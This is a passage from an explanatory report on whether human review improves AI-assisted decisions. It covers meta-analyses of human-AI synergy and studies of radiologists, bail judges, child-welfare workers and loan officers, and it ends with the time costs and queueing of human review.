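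Having a clinician review an insurer's denials might not increase errors, because software can be less accurate in its denials than overall. Suppose the software handles 10,000 requests, denies 1,000 and makes 500 errors, 300 of them among the denials. It is 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate when it denies. The clinician therefore reduces errors if the share of wrong denials she corrects is more than about 2.3 times the share of correct denials she overturns. If she corrects 30% of the wrong denials and overturns 3% of the correct ones, she removes 90 errors and adds 21.

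A bank that counts only its own money will want fewer overrides of the AI's refusals than the applicant does. If its officer wrongly overrides a refusal, the bank may lose most of an £8,000 loan. If she leaves a wrongful refusal in place, the bank loses the interest it would have earned, and the applicant bears the rest of the harm. This is a reason for a law to decide how much each error counts, or to require the review, instead of leaving the choice to the lender.

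### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on whether people meet the break-even condition. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the loan officer does.

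The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the meta-analysis converts each result to Hedges' *g*. *g* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. If people with AI average 72 points, people without it average 66, and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A *g* of −0.23 doesn't mean 23% more errors, because converting *g* back to errors depends on how widely scores varied in each experiment.

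On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, a result called human augmentation, with an effect size (*g*) of +0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But there was no human–AI synergy on average, because the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an effect size of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

A welfare office that must by law have an official decide can't use the AI alone, so it should care whether its officials decide better with the AI than without it. Legislators considering such a law also need to know how officials using the AI compare with the AI alone, because the law would prevent agencies from using the AI alone.

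When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = +0.46). When the AI was better, giving people the final say lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). Both results appeared in one set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
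| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Since the AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks, people could improve on it only if the share of its errors they corrected was more than about 2.7 times the share of its right answers they spoiled. To reach 90% accuracy in the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never spoiled a right answer. In the hotel review task, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its right answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The figures are consistent with this, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

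Results varied greatly between experiments. Nearly 98% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular bank. Synergy was lower in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), than in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, though this could be chance). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. There were signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the +0.64 may be somewhat too high. There were no signs of similar bias in the synergy results.

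Comparison with the better performer, human or AI, is also a demanding test. Experimenters learn which is better only after measuring both, and if the two are close, part of the winner's lead may be luck. A bank choosing in advance could pick the wrong one. This matters less where the AI is far ahead, which is also where the losses were concentrated.

Most of the experiments used a single measure, such as accuracy, that gives every mistake equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including people can be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average, if those people prevent rare but very harmful errors. They recommend measures that weight errors by their expected harm. Until experimenters use such measures more often, readers can infer little from the average of −0.23 about whether review is worthwhile in radiology or bail hearings, two of the settings Vaccaro and colleagues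 mention.

### Did people have a fair chance?

An officer can't learn when to distrust the software if nobody tells her which decisions were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that supplied the 106 experiments. In the typical study, participants came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer afterwards.

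Results were tentatively better with feedback. Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the plausible range for each average included zero. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's output, with synergy at +0.30 when they got feedback and −0.31 when they didn't. Explanations may help people who can check over time whether the software's reasons lead to right answers, but simply persuade people who can't.

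None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the ten papers might explain the difference. Only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. But the re-analysis could understate the benefit, because most of the studies averaged performance over all cases, including the early ones that people judged before they had learned much.

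The bank's officer works in conditions closer to those in the studies without feedback. She may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. Someone checking whether software has read an invoice correctly could get feedback in minutes and should find it easier to improve.

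A separate criticism concerns what experimenters tell participants beforehand. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can call people's decisions biased only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know their options, how the experimenters will score each one, and enough about the odds to form a sensible estimate. Their decisions should then be judged by what they knew, so someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

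A hypothetical experiment shows what can go wrong. Participants decide whether to book flights after seeing details of each flight, an AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and a figure for the AI's confidence. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. Nobody tells them how often flights are late, or exactly what the confidence figure means. People who also see explanations follow bad predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But even a perfect reasoner couldn't have worked out the best choice from this information, so the researchers have no standard for calling the participants' reliance excessive.

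One review checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found that 39 drew conclusions about flaws in how people decided. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to justify such conclusions. Only seven clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants as to judge them. The 46 studies came from another survey, covering 2018 to 2021, and only some of them are in the meta-analysis.

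Hullman and colleagues' criticism casts more doubt on explanations of the −0.23 than on the figure itself. They accept that a randomised experiment can show that one condition produced more accurate decisions than another, even if nobody defined the best choice. If people with the final say scored below the AI alone, that result holds whether or not bias caused it. Whether better instructions would have closed the gap can't be determined from the scores.

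Hullman and colleagues separate four ways to lose accuracy: starting with the wrong idea of how common something is, misreading the information, drawing the wrong conclusion from it, and making a poor choice despite a sound conclusion. An employer choosing a remedy needs to know which of these is happening. If a loan officer thinks 20% of applicants default when only 5% do, she needs the right figure, and a warning about automation bias won't help her. If she misreads the software's confidence score, the bank should redesign the screen.

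### What newer models change

Most systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were traditional AI used for classification or prediction. The break-even condition applies to any system, but people's catch rates with an image classifier may not hold for a language model that can generate answers to questions and arguments for its conclusions. The finding about relative ability is more likely to carry over. If it does, a human final decision becomes more likely to add errors to a task once AI outperforms people at it.

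Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, this time including only experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers).

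AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the papers, and the team checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. Still, the same pattern has now appeared in two groups of studies with almost no overlap. Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments.

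*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) measured the quantities in the formula almost directly. In the study, 416 people judged 3,957 items, including factual claims, possible lies by AI models and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer became the group's answer. Some groups worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, or worked through smaller subtasks for which Google's Gemini had usually filled in answers. The table shows what would happen if the group's answer replaced the model's. The wrong-override rates and Gemini's accuracy are derived from the study's other figures.

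| How people judged | AI alone | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 65.3% | 37% | 24% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 65.3% | 21% | 16% | 61.7% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 63.4% | 36% | 22% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 63.4% | 22% | 11% | 64.5% |

With both kinds of help, people were less likely to correct the model's errors, but also less likely to override its right answers. With Sonnet, the loss outweighed the gain. With Gemini, people overrode right answers half as often, which was enough to put them about a point above the model alone. People can therefore catch fewer of a model's errors and still make better decisions overall. But the study can't establish that the help caused these changes, and each kind of help was used with a different model, so the results don't show which kind is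 better.

On one set of unsafe plans, people working alone judged 89.7% correctly. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, while it rose on safe plans. If approving a dangerous plan does far more harm than rejecting a harmless one, assistance could make the outcome worse even when it improves overall accuracy.

The same data support keeping a person among the checkers, because people's errors overlapped less with each model's than the two models' errors did with each other. Someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would score 78% to 79% by choosing between a person and a model, and 75% by choosing between the two models. A second AI, one of the checks Palmer recommends, would therefore miss some errors that people catch. But it is hard to know when to believe the person, and the methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the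 answers did little to raise the score on average.

Employers have some control over these rates through what they show the reviewer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind in which people judged difficult sentences with the help of different parts of an AI's output. When people saw the AI's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. In the formula's terms, the wrong-override rate fell without a drop in the catch rate. The bank could similarly show its officer the applicant's payment records before the software's recommendation, or without it.

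In a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at the task, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were when working alone. This result and the growing reliance that Spatola found are both reasons to keep testing reviewers over time.

Being able to question the AI may matter as well. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Alone, people got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%, and together they did better than either. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone.

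Riedl and Weidmann also applied this method to an older experiment in which the AI explained its advice but couldn't reply. On every item where that advice was wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. The difference does fit what Chiodo and colleagues expect, that people contribute more when they can pass work back and forth with the machine. One-way advice is enough under most laws that require a human decision.

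GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its lead over these participants was modest. When a model's lead is larger, people have fewer errors to find. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared members of the public, who scored 49.9%, with GPT-5-mini, which scored 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Showing people the model's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident improved their accuracy mainly where the model was already right. Specialists might have caught more of its mistakes, particularly on the graduate-level science questions.

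Both of these 2026 studies also chose tasks that are hard for current models, because people would otherwise have had little to correct. Shi and colleagues set out to use only datasets on which a test model scored below 70%. Xu and colleagues excluded a set of short factual questions from their tests of combined judgement because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly. To improve on that, a reviewer would need a catch rate about 58 times her wrong-override rate. The human groups got 81.7% of those questions right without help, so replacing the model's answers with theirs would have produced roughly ten times as many errors.

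## What happens with doctors, judges and caseworkers

Studies of professionals such as radiologists and bail judges test whether expertise and real consequences make people better at overriding an AI. Participants in the typical laboratory experiment came for one session and had little at stake, whereas a radiologist has years of training and a bail judge's mistake can jail someone who would have turned up for trial.

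### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimate of the chance of disease, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

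The experiment first circulated in 2023 and used software from 2019, so it is better evidence of how doctors use an AI's advice than of how good the advice is today. Even that software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the software's, but on average made them no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the software didn't have, reduced their error by 4%.

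The AI's advice had no average effect on radiologists' performance because gains and losses cancelled out. They did better with it when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the disease, and worse when its estimate was in the middle range. The advice also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who had been confident, and usually right, that the patient was healthy.

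Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, using a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease, and the AI's evidence is the factor by which its estimate should multiply those odds. A perfect reasoner would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own (*d* = 1). In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own nearly full weight.

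Distrust doesn't seem to explain why radiologists underweight the AI, since only 16% of those surveyed thought it inaccurate. The researchers leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood the AI's numbers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people learn from AI recommendations, also found that people underweight the AI.

When software makes a radiologist less accurate, the cause is double-counting. Her estimate and the software's are based on the same X-ray, but she treats the software's as independent evidence. Giving the software's estimate too little weight can't by itself make her less accurate, because her own estimate still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

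Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray thinks the chance is 50%. The software's estimate is 40%. Because that is four times the usual rate, she takes it as further evidence of disease and, giving it the weight the researchers measured, raises her estimate to about 61%. But the software's estimate already takes the same shadow into account. If its estimate for shadows like this one is normally 60%, then 40% is evidence against disease, and she should have lowered her estimate.

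In 22.5% of readings, the AI's estimate favored one decision if treated as independent of the doctor's information and the opposite decision once the overlap was taken into account. Accuracy fell in those readings, as the model predicts. One remedy might be software that uses information the doctor hasn't seen. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring suggests that such an AI could produce a better team even if it were slightly weaker.

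Radiologists may also change how they respond to AI over years of use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted almost all.

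The doctors may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. Patient mortality did not change, which is evidence against a large harm, but mortality is an imprecise measure of whether individual diagnoses were correct.

### Wrong advice, planted on purpose

Experimenters can measure a catch rate directly by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of cancer risk, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

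The last column below applies the break-even formula to their results. It gives the accuracy above which an AI would do better without that group's review.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

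The most experienced group corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still followed them or made a different mistake more than half the time. Experience hardly changed how often people rejected correct suggestions, which all three groups did almost a fifth of the time. Some of these disagreements were between neighbouring categories and might not have changed a patient's treatment.

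Language models give doctors a different kind of help, because they can suggest diagnoses and give reasons for them. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases suit a language model, since someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

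Later trials have tested what happens when the model is wrong and when it advises on real patients. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, while the others scored 84.9%. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI, so the training didn't fully protect them from bad advice.

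In a larger study in Kenya, the AI checked clinicians' decisions instead of the other way round. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' notes and flagged possible problems, but clinicians were free to ignore its warnings. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study found no clear difference in how patients fared, and OpenAI, which helped run it, makes the model.

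The Nairobi clinicians formed an opinion before the AI gave its own, so they could not simply adopt its answer. That may be why the tool helped, though the study did not compare it with a tool that gave its advice first. The study shows that a clinician can still make the final decision without having to check the AI for errors.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, provides some of the strongest evidence that doctors and AI can work well together. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, at least one radiologist still read every image, but software scored each image for risk to determine whether a second would read it too. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

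*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. The main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Many of these are cancers that screening missed.

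| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 against 93. That difference could be due to chance, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse. The share of cancers detected also rose without more false alarms, and that rise is less likely to be due to chance. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

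The MASAI trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it shows how AI can help radiologists. No group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software's own readings.

Another difference from the chest X-ray experiment is that the software in Sweden mainly determined how much human attention each image received. A radiologist could therefore benefit from it without working out how to combine its estimate with her own. This is a plausible reason for the better result, but the two studies also used different software, diseases and measures of success.

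### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

A bail judge decides whether someone charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm used factors such as age and criminal record to score each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention based on that score.

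Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, so the two kinds of override were similar in number.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may agree with it about risk but want to release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 defendants in 100, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the city had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores.

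A defendant whom the judge jailed had no chance to miss court, so nobody knows whether he would have. The researchers could estimate this because the city's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and how those defendants behaved indicates how similar defendants jailed by other judges would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and were also fairer.

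The better and worse judges had similar politics, demographics and years of experience. They overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked alike on paper, so their override rates would not have shown which judges were better. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

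NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) found that recent events affected the worse judges more. After these judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell, by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. The better judges showed no such reaction.

The researchers found similar results when they counted only violent arrests, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and charges, so some other goal, such as preventing violence, probably doesn't explain the judges' decisions. State law also required these judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. In a sentencing hearing, where a judge may weigh several aims, an algorithm that predicts only one of them would be a much weaker standard.

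The findings don't justify letting all judges override recommendations freely, or barring all of them from doing so. But a court that wanted to reserve overrides for the best 10% would struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of judges who override well, but most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which ones do.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

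When someone reports possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, software has given the worker a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what happened when a technical fault made the software show wrong scores, often because it recorded a family's history as zero. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores, which gave them a natural version of the planted-error experiment.

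The workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. When the software showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, they sent an investigator almost 60% of the time, compared with around 30% when a score in that range was correct or too high. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have treated both groups of cases alike.

Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of the marked cases, and 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. So when a fault exaggerated risk, investigators still went to many families the software would not otherwise have marked.

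Investigators' later decisions suggest that the call workers were right about the low scores. Among investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigators' decisions were also human judgements, but they followed a home visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good result. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's real history in the county's records. They had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, and they had the authority to disagree with it. People with access to the records could also notice this kind of fault. The records would have helped less if the software had read the history correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. It is uncertain whether workers hired after 2016 would do as well.

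A later experiment by Grimon and Mills (2025), *Better Together?*, tested whether such a score protects children. It gave teams of child-protection workers a similar score, which they could ignore, for a random subset of 4,681 reports. Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score, as they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Their meeting notes suggest that, with the family's past already summarised, they spent more of the discussion on what had changed and whether a visit would help. The software predicted which children were at risk of removal from home, not which would benefit from an investigation.

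Legal and practical obstacles prevented a test of the algorithm alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated how it would have performed. They concluded that the teams using it probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally. This would be human–AI synergy, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the 21% reduction, which comes from the randomised comparison.

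### Discrimination by the overseer

European law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested that idea in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

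Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference. Professionals followed the AI in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, according to Gaudeul and colleagues' conference summary. Human oversight did not stop the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced bias against women but not bias by nationality, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

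The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the biased model. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant worked or how much the borrower repaid, and the biased model predicted this more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85% on the researchers' data). In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness if the two conflicted. A loan officer at a real bank may face the same conflict, so the incentives make the experiment more realistic in this respect.

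Overrides can also bias decisions when the tool itself is neutral. A Data Collaborative for Justice study, reported by the New York news site Hell Gate, found that the city's judges departed from a release tool's advice more often for Black and Hispanic defendants. In Allegheny County, introducing the risk score did not clearly change the racial gap in investigations.

Grimon and Mills found signs that people and software can correct each other's biases. Workers with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, whom they had previously investigated unusually often. In the simulation, workers also avoided some of the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families that the algorithm alone would have produced. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the finding about them needs confirmation.

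Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few hiring studies have compared the fairness of recruiters, AI and the two together. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends telling professionals when they should override a system and giving them data on their own decisions and possible biases. The experiment tested neither measure, but its results are a reason not to rely on human approval to prevent discrimination.

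### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who relies on AI for long enough may get worse at the task she is supposed to check it on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. If the fall was real and AI caused it, doctors who had grown used to the software were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one in 17 of the patients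 they examined without it.

Critics object that the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Workload did rise, from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including 734 done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The patients may have differed too.

The results with AI strengthen this objection. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection, so the lower rate suggests that patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

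The study is therefore weak evidence that doctors lost skill, but it is a reason to investigate further. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for a year, then compare how both groups perform without it. The answer matters to hospitals because software sometimes fails and doctors then have to work without it. Wharton researcher Prasanna Tambe suggests occasionally taking the AI away to keep people's skills sharp, which would also let hospitals measure whether those skills were declining.

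New doctors may be at greater risk than experienced ones. The Allegheny call workers could spot a faulty score partly because they had once worked without any score. Someone who trains with the software from the first day may never acquire the skill, and a before-and-after study of experienced doctors would not detect that.

### What separates good overriders from bad ones

Private information helps when it predicts the outcome and the person uses it consistently. The better bail judges and the Allegheny call workers both had such information, and radiologists improved when they saw the patient's history. The worse bail judges received the same reports as the better ones but gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which only weakly predicts whether a defendant will return to court. Giving a reviewer more facts can therefore lead to more bad overrides unless she also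 learns which facts predict the outcome.

Learning this requires feedback, and the feedback professionals get is often distorted. A bail judge may hear when a defendant she released commits a violent crime, but she can never find out whether a defendant she jailed would have behaved well. If she learns only from the cases she hears about, she will become harsher even if her earlier decisions were sound.

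Feedback could also teach people how good their own judgement is. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI, and neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding by Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, that radiologists with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more. A hospital could measure how well doctors judge their own ability by asking how sure they are of each diagnosis and comparing their answers with the results. None of these studies varied feedback at random either, so its effect on overrides is still uncertain.

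Time seems necessary, but it doesn't distinguish the people who overrode recommendations well in these studies. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the best 10% worked under the same conditions as the rest. Child-protection teams also had only minutes for each report, but they did well working in groups of about five, where one member typically looked up a source of information while another wrote down the main points. Extra time is of little use to reviewers who have no information to consult beyond the recommendation.

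Incentives affect which mistakes a professional is willing to risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the blame a judge risks for a decision. If a defendant she releases commits a crime, she can point out that the algorithm advised release, but she can't if she overrode its advice to detain him.

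Paying people to be accurate may not be enough to make them use AI well. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that they were more likely to win if their estimates were accurate, but the bonus didn't significantly change the effect of AI. Trying harder for a bonus won't teach a radiologist that she is counting the same evidence twice, once in her own reading and once in the AI's.

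Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, argues that motivating people to check AI recommendations also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose a loan officer values the effort of a careful check at £2, and careful checks catch half of the software's errors. If the software is wrong in 5% of files, she finds one error in every 40 checks, so the bank would have to pay her at least £80 per error to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong in 1% of files, she finds one in every 200, and the minimum payment rises to £400. The bank would also have to verify each error she reported, because a bonus that large would tempt her to override correct recommendations too.

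## What human review costs in time

A bank that wants its officers to check recommendations carefully has to give them time. If its software handles 10,000 cases a day and an officer spends three minutes on each, the checks take 500 hours a day, the work of about 83 officers reviewing for six hours each.

Whether that time is well spent depends on how many errors it removes. For example, an officer might correct 30% of the software's errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct recommendations. If the software is 80% accurate, 10,000 reviews leave 360 fewer errors, so removing each one takes almost an hour and a half of staff time. If it is 90% accurate, the same reviews leave only 30 fewer errors, and each takes nearly 17 hours to remove. If it is 95% accurate, the bank's 500 hours of review increase the number of errors.

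Palmer argues in *The red flag for AI?* that having people audit every AI decision in real time throws away the technology's main strength, its speed. But human review can still keep much of the gain. If a loan file used to take an officer an hour and now takes her three minutes to check, she can handle 20 times as many. She can't exceed that however fast the software becomes, so Palmer's objection gets stronger as the software's share of the time approaches zero.

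### Why queues grow faster than the workload

If 10,000 cases arrive each day, 83 reviewers would not quite be enough. Working six hours a day at 20 cases an hour, they would clear 9,960 and leave 40 unreviewed, so the backlog would reach 10,000 cases after 250 working days. An 84th reviewer would stop the backlog growing but leave the team with almost no spare capacity, and waiting times rise sharply as spare capacity approaches zero.

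Suppose cases reach one reviewer at random moments, and she clears 20 an hour on average, some quickly and some slowly. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from a case's arrival to its completion is

mean time in hours = 1 / (20 − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of her time she is busy | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
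| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours |

A reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour has room for two more when 18 arrive, but only one more when 19 arrive. Going from 18 to 19 raises her workload by less than 6% but doubles the mean time from a case's arrival to her decision. She can't work ahead during quiet periods, so when several cases arrive together she falls behind and has only her spare capacity to catch up. If 20 or more arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing.

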